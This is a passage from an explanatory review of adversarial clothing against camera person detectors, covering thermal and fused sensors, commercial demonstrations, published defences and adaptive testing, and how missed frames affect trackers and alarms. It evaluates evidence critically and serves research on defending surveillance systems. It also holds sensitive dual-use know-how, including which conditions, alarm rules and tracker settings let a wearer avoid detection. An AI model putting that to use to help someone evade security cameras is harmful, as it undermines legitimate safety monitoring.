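Rankings can also reverse between papers. On YOLOv3, Zhou and colleagues reported success rates of 81% for the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues and 41% for AdvCaT. With varied poses and the same IoU threshold, Li and colleagues reported 8% for the 2022 texture and 23% for AdvCaT. Zhou and colleagues used a lower confidence threshold, which should have made evasion harder, so the scoring rule can't explain their higher figures. But their cameras looked down from 40 to 70 degrees, while Li and colleagues optimised UV-Attack for elevations of 0 to 30 degrees.

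In all of these comparisons, the team's own new design came first overall. This can happen without cheating, because a team naturally chooses test conditions that its design can handle and spends more time getting its own method to work than somebody else's. A low score for a rival design in such a paper is therefore weak evidence that the design is bad.

### Are the tested detectors current?

Many of the detectors in recent tests are old. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. Yan and colleagues (2026) and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested no YOLO version later than YOLOv9, from 2024. Zhu and colleagues and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* included YOLOv11. None of these five tests included YOLO26, the current model by Jocher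 and colleagues.

Old detectors are still worth testing, because an installed camera may run the same software for years. They also allow comparisons with earlier designs.

It isn't clear that newer detectors are always harder to evade. Yan and colleagues' pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN scored 56% on YOLOv9 but only 40% on the much older YOLOv3. Their pattern optimised on YOLOv8, however, did worse on YOLOv9 than on YOLOv3. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested UV-Attack on several stronger detectors, using a simulated person who stood still. It reached about 60% on ViTDet, which uses a transformer to process the image, but succeeded relatively rarely on the most accurate detector they tried, a version of Co-DETR. That version is a large model built for accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about the smaller real-time models that cameras are more likely to run.

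### Thermal cameras

An ordinary camera records the light that clothes reflect, so a printed pattern appears in the image. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off. Two colours of ink on the same cloth usually have nearly the same temperature, so the boundary between them largely disappears in a thermal image. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a pattern that works in visible light to affect a thermal detector.

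Some systems combine both kinds of image to find people in darkness or bad weather. Zhu and colleagues tested clothing against four ways of doing this. Early fusion merges the two images before detection, mid-fusion merges the features the model extracts from them, and late fusion merges two sets of predictions. The fourth uses two separate detectors, one for each kind of image.

The table gives their filmed results for each detector. The earlier patch is a visible-thermal design that volunteers held. The last column corrects for misses with ordinary clothes, using Lian and colleagues' relative formula.

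| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Earlier patch | Adversarial clothing | Adversarial clothing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E (early fusion) | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% | 69% |
| Prob-M (mid-fusion) | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% | 71% |
| Prob-L (late fusion) | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% | 75% |
| YOLOv11, visible images | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% | 57% |
| YOLOv11, thermal images | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% | 60% |

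Adding a thermal sensor doesn't guarantee detection, though all of these results are white-box. The last two rows give separate miss rates for the two YOLOv11 detectors, 61.2% and 64.4%. If a system raises an alarm when either detector finds a person, the wearer has to evade both at once. Both could miss the person in anywhere from 26% to 61% of image pairs, or in 39% if their misses were independent. Zhu and colleagues' main results for the filmed test don't include this combined rate.

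In the digital tests, patterns transferred very unevenly between detectors. Patterns optimised on one of the three fusion detectors scored between 0.4% and 1.0% on YOLOv11, hardly more than ordinary clothes. A pattern optimised on YOLOv11 scored 38% to 86% on the fusion detectors.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the scoring. The YOLOv11 pattern scored 98.4% against YOLOv11 in the transfer matrix, lower than its separate scores on visible (98.8%) and thermal (99.4%) images. An average of the two couldn't be lower than both, so a success in the matrix probably means that both detectors missed the wearer. The fusion patterns may have evaded only one of the two YOLOv11 detectors. However, the same patterns scored 49% to 92% on a pair of Deformable DETR detectors, presumably under the same rule, so YOLOv11 seems to have been unusually hard to evade.

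Zhu and colleagues also optimised one pattern against all four systems together. It scored at least 96% on each, but these are again white-box results. It also transferred strongly to four systems not used in the optimisation, scoring between 76.4% and 99.0%, though only in the digital test.

Clothing designed only for thermal cameras has similar limits. In a digital test reported in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, a pattern optimised on the thermal version of YOLOv9 scored 58% on YOLOv8, 50% on YOLOv11 and 43% on Mask R-CNN. Optimising on several models raised those figures to 73–80%.

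Thermal patterns may also fade while someone is wearing them, which is hardly a concern with printed ones. The same researchers photographed volunteers over five hours and found that the ASR fell from 83.2% to 77.8%. These percentages are consistent with 600 images at each of six times, which would mean the clothing failed in 32 more images at the end than at the start. The decline was small but steady, so a thermal test should state how long the volunteers had been wearing the clothes.

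*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate above 80% for another visible and infrared design in physical tests. The design by Zhu and colleagues averaged 71% on film, but the two figures would be comparable only if both tests used similar detectors and thresholds and treated a miss by one sensor in the same way.

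At night, many security cameras illuminate the scene with near-infrared light, which people can't see, and record its reflection instead of relying on visible light or body heat. Inks that differ in colour may reflect near-infrared equally well, so a printed pattern could look quite different on these cameras. Zhu and colleagues used a phone and a thermal camera, so they didn't test this.

### Demonstrations on cameras and products

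Academic tests give measured rates, but on public models. A commercial camera may run a modified or retrained model with an unknown threshold, and its owner may only receive an alert on a phone. Evidence about such cameras comes mainly from journalists, artists and sellers, and its quality varies widely.

The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested products from several brands with a consumer security camera made by Imou. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration by the artist Simon Weckert. In August 2026, the technology news site TechSpot reported claims by Bill Swearingen, an American security professional who is raising money for a clothing line through his project noRecognition. The table separates Swearingen's software tests from his public demonstration.

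| Test | Target | Who ran it | Controls | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garments worn past a camera | One Imou camera that sends alerts | One reviewer for the Mozilla Foundation | A walk without the products | None reported for the camera |
| Weckert's shirt, held in front of the body | A YOLO model on Weckert's own camera | Weckert, with Koebler as the subject | The same person without the shirt, moments earlier and later | Twice in one session |
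| Swearingen's patterns, in software | 11 detection models | Swearingen | An ordinary T-shirt in an example on the project's site | No independent audit published |
| Swearingen's wrapped car | One Flock roadside camera | Swearingen and Donut Media, a car channel | No alert logs published | One public test |

Swearingen makes the broadest claims. He told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports, citing the project itself, that the scores come from digital tests with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models, which makes them white-box results. Also according to the project, no single pattern has beaten all 11 detectors. A person wearing one of the shirts would have only one pattern and might encounter any of the 11.

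Most of the 31 million tests were presumably steps in the search for better patterns, so their number doesn't show how often a finished pattern works. The most relevant result is the best one against a detector taken from a camera in real use, which missed its target in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%) and found it in the other 92. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 55% to 68%. The project's confidence threshold, 0.25, is lower than in any of the academic tests compared earlier, which makes this result somewhat more impressive.

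The public demonstration, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, used a patterned wrap on a Toyota Yaris. A car is rigid, much larger than a shirt and in a different object class, so the test provides almost no evidence about clothing. To show that the pattern worked even on the car, Swearingen would need to publish the camera's logs for the same car with and without the wrap. According to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the project had published no raw logs, complete video or independent audit.

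Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supports. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that Swearingen's material contains little technical detail, but also says that success on the 11 algorithms means the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. TechSpot says, more cautiously, that the algorithms include software used in systems associated with those companies. A complete product may use different settings, different training or several models, so results on the algorithms alone may not carry over to it.

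In Weckert's more direct demonstration, the box labelled "PERSON" disappeared from a screen when Koebler held the shirt in front of himself, and returned when he took it away. Since the person, camera and light stayed the same, this is good evidence that holding up the shirt caused the miss. It doesn't show that the pattern mattered, because any large piece of cloth would also have covered his torso. Holding up an ordinary floral shirt would have quickly tested whether the pattern made a difference. The demonstration also didn't include the folds and movement of a worn shirt.

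The article doesn't give the YOLO version. Weckert designed the shirt in response to police cameras at Kotbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station, but he told Koebler that he couldn't claim it worked on them because the police don't disclose their software. He plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. That is a sensible response to poor transfer, but it would leave owners of older shirts unsure whether theirs still work.

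**The Mozilla Foundation's test** is the most useful of these for a potential buyer, because the reviewer wasn't selling the clothes and used a camera that people have at home. She set the camera's app to notify her when it detected a human, then walked past without protection and again in each product. The camera sent no alert when she wore any of the garments from two brands, AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo. The same garments failed against a pose-estimation program, which locates parts of the body instead of drawing a box around a person. When she wore a pair of glasses, the camera still sent an alert, but her iPhone's face recognition stopped working. A colleague found that the glasses also stopped the face login on his Windows computer, which is the only repeat by a second person in any of these demonstrations.

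The review doesn't report how many times she walked past in each garment. If the camera reliably reported people in ordinary clothes, it would be unlikely to send no alert for several garments in a row by chance. But a shared cause, such as a pause the app imposes between notifications, could have suppressed all the alerts.

A stronger version of this test would take less than an hour. The reviewer could walk past ten times in an adversarial shirt and ten times in an ordinary patterned one, in random order, waiting long enough between walks for the app to reset. If every ordinary walk triggered an alert and no adversarial walk did, the probability of that split occurring by chance would be 1 in 184,756. The result would still apply only to one wearer, one place and one version of the camera's software, which the next update could change.

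## How defences are tested, and why many results do not hold

Most success rates in the earlier tests come from unprotected detectors. A camera operator could add a defence, meaning software or extra training that helps the detector find people despite an adversarial pattern. Researchers have published many defences with good results, but developed most of them against hand-held patches, which cover much less of the body than clothing. When Zhang and colleagues tested a single shirt and pair of trousers on video against nine defences, the wearer evaded each one in at least 64.84% of frames.

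### Four kinds of defence

**Cleaning the image** is the most common defence. Before the detector runs, software finds suspicious regions and blurs, masks or repaints them. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and tones down the regions where they differ most. Jedi slides a window across the image and measures entropy, roughly how unpredictable the pixels are, then completes the outline of each high-entropy region and paints over it. Segment and Complete (SAC) and NAPGuard use a separate model, trained on examples of adversarial patches, to locate new ones. All of these methods work only if the pattern looks different from the rest of the scene and enough of the person remains visible once it is removed. The second condition is a problem if the pattern covers a whole outfit.

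**Limiting unusual features** is a defence applied inside the detector. Before predicting boxes, a detector converts each part of the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Adversarial patches usually produce vectors of larger magnitude than ordinary objects, so Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) caps the magnitude. This works only against patterns that need an unusually large magnitude to have an effect.

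**Adversarial training** changes the detector itself. At each training step, software alters the image in a way calculated to increase the detector's errors, then adjusts the detector to find the objects anyway. This defence works only if training on these changes prepares the detector for the patterns that people later wear. Zhang and colleagues used a detector trained on images with only faint noise, at most 4 units per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, and no adversarial clothing.

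**Adding a protective frame** leaves the detector unchanged. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022) describes a border pattern that software adds around each image. Its designers optimise the frame together with an attacking patch so that the frame counteracts the patch. The defence relies on the assumption that a frame at the edge can offset a pattern anywhere in the image, including one unlike the patches used to design it.

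### What happens when the patch grows

Before testing clothes, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a larger patch alone could defeat a defence. They chose FNC because its design does not depend on patch size, and they digitally inserted square patches into photographs of pedestrians.

At the usual size, each side of the patch is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. In a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the patch is a 45-pixel square covering 10% of the area. At this size, Faster R-CNN with FNC had an average precision (AP) above 53% against every patch tested, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector.

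The researchers then enlarged the patch in steps, up to 1.5 times the original width and 2.25 times the area, or 22.5% of the box in the example. They kept the pattern at 300 by 300 pixels, so the larger patches did not give the optimiser more values to adjust. FNC kept the AP above 60% against patches optimised on the undefended detector. The AP fell quickly against adaptive patches, which were optimised with FNC in place, and at the largest size it was no better than the undefended detector's.

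A test with the usual patch, or with larger patches designed without taking the defence into account, would have made FNC look effective. Clothing covers more of the body than the largest patch in this experiment, so a result for a small patch is weak evidence of how well a defence works against a full outfit.

### Nine defences against the same clothes

Zhang and colleagues first tested adversarial clothing digitally on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Whichever defence they added, average precision on figures wearing the clothing was at most 5.97% for Faster R-CNN and 6.74% for FCOS.

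They then had four outfits made and filmed them on two actors turning in front of the camera, using only Faster R-CNN. They had optimised one outfit against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector and one against FNC. The fourth, the joint outfit, came from optimising against all three together. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), so lower figures are better for the defence:

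| Defence | Kind | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for adversarial training | Outfit for FNC | Joint outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% |
| FNC | Features | 95.3% | 46.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| APE | Features | 92.2% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| LGS | Cleaning | 28.1% | 78.9% | 13.3% | 82.8% |
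| IDBD | Cleaning | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| SAC | Cleaning | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Jedi | Cleaning | 78.9% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | Cleaning | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Defensive frame | Frame | 72.7% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 81.3% |

(The abstract gives 96.06% for the joint outfit against the undefended detector, but the results table gives 96.09%.)

The joint outfit was optimised against only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC, so it had to transfer to the other seven. SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as the undefended detector on all four outfits, probably because they didn't detect the clothing as a patch and so left the images essentially unchanged. Jedi did worse than no defence on two outfits, perhaps because it painted over parts of the body that the detector needed.

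The paper's title slightly overstates the result in saying that the clothes "broke" all nine defences. With adversarial training, the detector still found the wearer of the joint outfit in 35% of frames, compared with 4% without a defence. The joint outfit's ASR was above 80% against every defence from directly in front, but most defences did best from the side, where less of the pattern was visible. The ASR fell against most defences as the wearer moved further away, though it stayed above 20% at every distance tested. The 64.84% minimum therefore applies to the main filmed test, about 4 metres from the camera, and not to every distance.

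### Why a defence needs an adaptive test

The adversarial training row shows how misleading a test can be when the pattern's designer has ignored the defence. Against the adversarially trained detector, the outfit optimised on the undefended detector had an ASR of only 5.5%, which would have made the defence look excellent. The outfit optimised on the adversarially trained detector itself had an ASR of 76.6%.

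An adaptive test includes the defence in the optimisation loop, so the software searches for patterns that evade the complete system. Some defences make this difficult. For example, a mask that either covers a pixel or doesn't gives the optimiser no gradual change to follow, so testers have to replace that step with an approximation. If the approximation is poor, the attack fails and the defence looks stronger than it is.

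Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive tests only on adversarial training and FNC. The other seven defences didn't need them because they had already failed an easier test, against clothing optimised on the undefended detector. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, that simple attacks with full access to the model easily broke most existing image-cleaning defences.

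Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 11 patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and found large differences under adaptive attack. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD, another image-cleaning method, remained relatively robust. They attribute PAD's result to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes attacks hard to optimise. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because another team might find a better way to optimise attacks against the same model.

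A fair objection to adaptive tests is that somebody walking past a camera rarely knows what defence it uses, and non-adaptive tests are closer to that situation. But a camera maker may sell the same defence for years, which gives designers time to find out about it. The joint outfit also worked against seven defences that its designers had left out of the optimisation. Non-adaptive results are useful for estimating how a defence performs against existing clothes, but they are little help in predicting how it will perform once designers target it.

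Defenders can also respond by training on the new patterns. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly alternated between creating new patches and training a new YOLOv10 detector on them. Later detectors were more robust than earlier ones, but patches from a further round still lowered their performance, so a detector that passes one adaptive test may still be vulnerable to the next set of patches.

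### Newer defences tested on full-body clothing

Two newer defences did much better in adaptive tests on digital clothing. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended adversarial training by combining small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. The software places a patch at random within an object's box, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that most influence the detector's errors.

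Training with patches alone gave an AP of only 1.6% on the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues. Adding the noise raised it to 24.9%, and choosing the most influential squares raised it further, to about 60%. Training on larger patches didn't help. In a version with 16 squares, doubling the patch's width cut the AP from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because the patches hid too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

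*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines image cleaning with adversarial training in a method called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). ASD separates an image into fine and coarse detail, blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong, and passes the result to an adversarially trained detector. It repeats this at several levels of detail, because the same pattern looks finer from further away, and merges the detection boxes. A designer could evade the blurring with a low-contrast pattern, but the adversarial training is meant to deal with such patterns.

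The two papers used very similar digital tests, and the earlier form of adversarial training scored almost the same in both, so a rough comparison is possible. These are AP scores for Faster R-CNN, with adaptive patterns in the last two columns:

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | 2022 texture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 96% | 29–31% | 40% |
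| PBCAT | 95% | 60% | 56% |
| ASD without adversarial training | 96% | 16% | 5% |
| ASD with adversarial training | 96% | 70% | 55% |

Zhang, Chang and colleagues report an improvement of 21.73 points over previous defences, averaged over two patch designs and two clothing designs, but they did not include PBCAT in the comparison. ASD was about 10 points better than PBCAT on one clothing design and 2 points worse on the other. Results for both methods also varied between detectors. On AdvCaT, the AP with FCOS was only 26% for PBCAT and 32% for ASD.

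The filmed results are weaker evidence than they appear. Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran ASD on 192 frames of each of two clothing designs and reported an AP of 100% for both. But the clothes had been made to fool an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100% on the same frames. In the 2025 clothing test, adversarial training also did very well on film until the researchers made clothes specifically to fool it. Li, Zhu and colleagues also used existing videos, and reported only that their detector found the wearers in most frames.

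Both papers also leave out a clothing pattern that is harder to defend against. The 2022 texture has to repeat across the cloth, and AdvCaT has to resemble camouflage, which limits the optimiser. The pattern in the 2025 clothing test had neither restriction. It reduced an earlier adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to an AP of about 6%, compared with 29% to 40% for the restricted designs. Testing PBCAT and ASD on an unrestricted pattern, then filming clothes made specifically for each defence, would show how much of their advantage remains.

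Results on other clothing also give reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences, including Jedi, NAPGuard, PAD and adversarial training, against their visible-thermal clothing. The clothing's attack success rate (ASR) remained at least 70% against each defence.

### Comparing a frame with earlier ones

The defences described so far process each image separately, although a video system could also use its detections from earlier frames. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a defence for self-driving cars that compares the detector's current output with its output for an earlier frame. If objects suddenly disappear, ADAV runs a second stage to deal with a possible patch. Otherwise, it skips that stage to save time.

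ADAV targets patches that make a detector lose every object in the image, which is much more obvious than losing one person. Someone who enters the view already wearing adversarial clothing may never produce a detection that could disappear. The comparison should be more useful when the clothing works only some of the time, but a test would need to use whole walks, including the moment the wearer comes into view.

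### Guarantees up to a stated size

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a particular image, no pattern within stated limits can change the protected result, so testers do not need to try every possible adaptive attack. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against patches in 2020.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) applies the idea to object detection. The software masks different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version. If one mask hides the whole patch but leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can find the person in that version, whatever the patch looks like. A separate procedure checks whether this holds for every permitted patch position.

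The published evaluation allows a patch covering 1% of the image, which is a square about 42 pixels wide in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. A person whose box measures 100 by 200 pixels takes up 11.6% of that image, so clothing that fills half the box covers 5.8%, almost six times the limit. Clothing on a person under about 83 pixels tall would be within the limit, but a mask that hid all of it would also hide most of the person. *ObjectSeeker* gives this as a reason for its relatively low certified recall when the patch may cover the object.

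*PatchDEMUX* (2025) has a certified AP of about 42% to 45% against a patch covering up to 2% of the image. It protects classifiers that list what an image contains, not detectors that draw boxes. Adversarial clothing has not disproved either guarantee, because full-body patterns usually fall outside the limits of the proofs.

Certified defences can also score lower than uncertified ones on ordinary patch tests. With one patch per person, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69% for YOLOv3 with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet, which is uncertified. NutNet's score applies only to the attack tested, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its limits. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises exponentially with the number of patches, which would be a problem in a crowd.

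### What a defence costs in ordinary use

Almost everyone who passes a camera is wearing ordinary clothes, so even a small loss of accuracy on these people could outweigh the benefit of catching a rare adversarial outfit. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports a loss of about 1% for ObjectSeeker. In tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the defensive frame caused a much larger loss, lowering Faster R-CNN's AP on ordinary pedestrian photographs from 96.2% to 69.1%.

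Patterned clothes need a separate test, because a defence may mistake a floral shirt for an attack. Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that blurring a harmless print matters little, since a detector doesn't need the print to recognise a person, but this seems true of only some defences. SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 88.5% to 48.5% on figures in a random texture. In a filmed patch test, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them.

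The detector can also make the opposite error and draw a box where there is nobody. An operator could measure how often this happens by running the detector with and without the defence on a week of ordinary footage, then counting false alarms and missed people separately.

Some defences are too slow for live video at 30 frames per second. ASD increased Faster R-CNN's processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 3080 graphics card, which lowers the maximum from about 44 frames per second to 18. A version using only one level of detail took 23.3 milliseconds, but AP against an adaptive patch dropped from 88% to 79%. PAD took about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, and *AdROD* (2026), a defence for self-driving cars, averaged 13.9 frames per second.

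Claims that a defence runs in real time should include its speed. *PatchBlock* (2026), an image-cleaning defence for small devices, reports running times of 0.326 to 1.384 seconds on pedestrian photographs and calls them feasible for real-time use. If those are times per image, the system would process about 0.7 to 3 frames per second.

Adversarial training happens before the detector is used, so it adds no processing time per frame. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards. The detector's main image-processing network must also have had adversarial training already, and Li, Zhu and colleagues left out YOLO models because no suitable network was available. Zhang, Chang and colleagues adversarially trained a version of YOLOv8 by replacing its main network, but its AP on ordinary pedestrian photographs was only 66%, compared with 96% for their adversarially trained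 Faster R-CNN.

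## How missed frames affect tracking, alarms and identification

A camera system rarely acts on a single frame. Tracking software links the detector's boxes into paths, alarm rules often require several detections, and identification software may need only one good view of a face or body. The same missed frames can therefore disable one part of a system and hardly affect another. For example, the 2020 T-shirt made a detector miss its wearer in 57% of frames. At that rate, an alarm that checks ten frames will usually still go off, and face recognition may work as normal.

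### How a tracker starts, keeps and drops a path

Most trackers depend on a detector for their input. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object it is following. When a new frame arrives, it predicts where each object should be and matches these predictions to the detector's new boxes, usually by how much they overlap. It then uses each matched box to correct the stored position and velocity.

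Two tracker settings limit the effect of detection errors. The hit count is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker starts a path, which prevents a momentary false detection from becoming a path. The reserved age is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a path that has no matching box. Jia and colleagues cite recommended values of 0.2 seconds for the hit count and 2 seconds for the reserved age, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. They add that working systems often use lower values.

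Suppose the detector misses a tracked person for one second. The tracker keeps predicting where they should be. If they reappear close to that place, the old path continues, even though the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% during that second. If the gap lasts three seconds, the tracker drops the path after two seconds and treats the person as somebody new when they reappear. A shorter gap can also break the path if the person changes direction during it.

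Trackers differ in how they handle lost and new paths. The pedestrian trackers described in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) keep a lost path for about 30 frames and start a new path for any box that doesn't match an existing one. Some also compare people's appearance, which helps when two paths cross.

A tracker may use boxes that a clothing test would count as misses. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *PapMOT* that ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, sorts boxes into high and low scores and tries to match both groups to its predictions. If a pattern lowers the wearer's score from 0.72 to 0.3, a test with a threshold of 0.5 records an evasion, but ByteTrack might still use the box to continue the wearer's path.

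The rule for starting a path is especially important for clothing, because the wearer usually enters the view with the garment already on. Suppose the tracker needs six detections in a row to start a path, and the wearer is in view for 300 frames. If the detector has a 57% chance of missing the wearer in each frame, independent of the other frames, the tracker has about a 66% chance of starting a path. With a miss rate of 86%, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

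But real detections tend to come in groups, which makes such runs much more likely. In the filmed test by Zhou and colleagues, the clips with any detections had them in about 41 frames on average. At their 60 frames per second, the recommended hit count would be 12 frames. A single block of 41 detections would easily start a path, but 41 isolated ones would not, and the published scores don't show which pattern the clips had.

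### Where the 98% figure comes from

In a study of self-driving cars rather than surveillance, Jia and colleagues argued that an attack that only hides an object from the detector needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking, and that no existing attack had achieved this.

The 98.3% figure is calculated rather than measured. If the tracker keeps a path for 60 frames without detecting the object, hiding the object in 59 of those frames (98.3%) isn't enough to make the tracker drop the path. With a limit of five frames, which was also tested, the same calculation would give 4/5, or 80%.

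Their experiment used 20 driving clips and altered the video digitally. With the 60-frame limit, attacks that hid a vehicle for fewer than 60 frames succeeded up to about 25% of the time, because a change of direction during the gap sometimes stopped the tracker from matching the vehicle to its old path.

The 98% figure is also a poor pass mark for clothing, because a tracker responds to the order of the misses as well as their number. If the detector finds someone in 240 frames and then misses them in the next 60, the ASR is only 20%, but the tracker drops the path. If the detector misses a wearer in every sixth frame, the ASR is 17%, but a tracker with a hit count of six would never start a path for them. With the same tracker settings, the required success rate can therefore be 17% to prevent a path from starting or 98% to break an existing one.

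Lin and colleagues found that trackers were similarly resistant to gaps in detection when they altered pedestrian videos digitally. A 90% success rate was hard to reach even when attacks hid a person in as many as 20 frames. In both studies, attacks aimed at the tracker needed far fewer frames than attacks that only hid the target.

### Clothing tests with pedestrian trackers

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) concludes that scores from separate frames can't reliably show how robust a surveillance system is. It notes that hiding a person may suppress an alarm, while tracking errors may give one person several identities or create a path for somebody who isn't there. The survey has no new measurements but describes recent work that tests tracking as well as detection.

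Huang and colleagues tested their 2026 clothing for high-mounted cameras on trackers as well as single-frame detectors. They report that it also worked against Sparse4D-v3, a system that combines information over time. This makes their study more relevant to a working camera system than one that tests only detectors.

Long and colleagues also ran physical tests on pedestrian tracking, but printed their patterns on foam boards. They argue that patches designed only to fool a detector don't disrupt tracking enough. In their example, such a patch created a false new identity but left the real person's identity unchanged. For comparison, they tested the 2019 patch and the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues, each sized at a third of the person's box. The texture was designed to cover a whole garment, so a weak result at that size wouldn't show how well the full garment works against a tracker.

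Newer trackers may respond differently to missed frames. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tests five that carry information about each person forward inside the model, instead of linking separate boxes afterwards. The simple rules for starting and dropping a path may not apply to them. The attacks were digital changes and simulated camera interference, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of clothing.

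The usual tracking scores are also hard to apply to a single wearer. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a person's path a different identity. A low number of switches could mean that the clothing had no effect, or that it worked so well that the tracker never started a path. Other standard scores cover everyone in the scene, so losing one person in a crowd barely changes them.

Long and colleagues partly correct for this with a tracking attack success rate (TASR). It uses two standard scores: MOTA, which falls with missed people, false boxes and identity switches, and IDF1, which measures how consistently people keep the same identity:

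TASR = (fall in MOTA + fall in IDF1) / (2 × share of boxes attacked)

Suppose a tracker follows 20 people perfectly, each for the same length of time. If one of them instead wears clothing that hides them from the tracker throughout, MOTA falls by 5 points and IDF1 by about 2.6. The TASR is (0.05 + 0.026) / (2 × 0.05), or about 76%, even though the wearer evaded the tracker completely.

A clothing test would be easier to interpret if it reported three simpler figures: the share of walks with no path, the share of each walk covered by a path, and the number of separate paths the tracker gave the wearer. It should report the same figures for the wearer in ordinary clothes, since trackers also lose people who aren't wearing adversarial clothing.

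### How often an alarm would fail

Suppose a system samples ten frames from a walk and the detector misses the wearer in 57% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of no detection is 0.57^10, or about 0.4%. An alarm that needs only one detection would almost always go off, but some alarm rules may need more than one before they alert a guard.

If the alarm needs three detections, it fails when there are none, one or two. The probabilities are about 0.4%, 2.7% and 9.3%, which add up to about 12%. The same shirt is therefore about 34 times as likely to get past this alarm as an alarm that needs only one detection, although the detector's output is the same.

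The calculation is less reliable when misses cluster, as they did in the filmed clips by Zhou and colleagues. The detector missed the wearer throughout 19 of those 48 clips and in about 77% of frames, on average, in the other 29. The last row of the table estimates what would happen if a system sampled ten frames from each clip. It assumes independent misses within each of the 29 clips, at the same 77% rate:

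| Miss rate | Alarm needs one detection: chance of failure | Alarm needs three detections: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 57%, independent | 0.4% | 12% |
| 86%, independent | 23% | 85% |
| 86%, grouped by clip | 44% | 75% |

Grouping the misses helps the wearer avoid the one-detection alarm, which fails nearly twice as often because many clips have no detections at all. It makes the three-detection alarm more likely to catch the wearer, because the detections are concentrated in fewer clips and those clips are more likely to reach three.

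In the most extreme case, the detector would find the wearer in all ten frames or in none. With an average miss rate of 57%, both alarms would fail 57% of the time. Ten consecutive frames are probably close to this case.

The one-detection rule catches more wearers, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose the detector draws a false person box in 2% of frames of an empty room. If these errors are independent, at least one appears in 18% of ten-frame samples, but three or more appear in only about 0.09%. The three-detection rule is therefore much better at limiting false alarms in ordinary use, although it gives someone in adversarial clothing a better chance of avoiding an alarm. It is less useful when the detector mistakes an object, such as a coat stand, for a person in every frame.

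Some alarms depend on a path instead of a number of boxes. For example, a loitering alarm may go off when one path lasts more than a minute. If a long gap breaks the path every 40 seconds, the alarm may never go off, even though the detector finds the person most of the time. With the same gaps, a system that counts visitors by counting paths could count one person several times.

### Finding a face without finding a person

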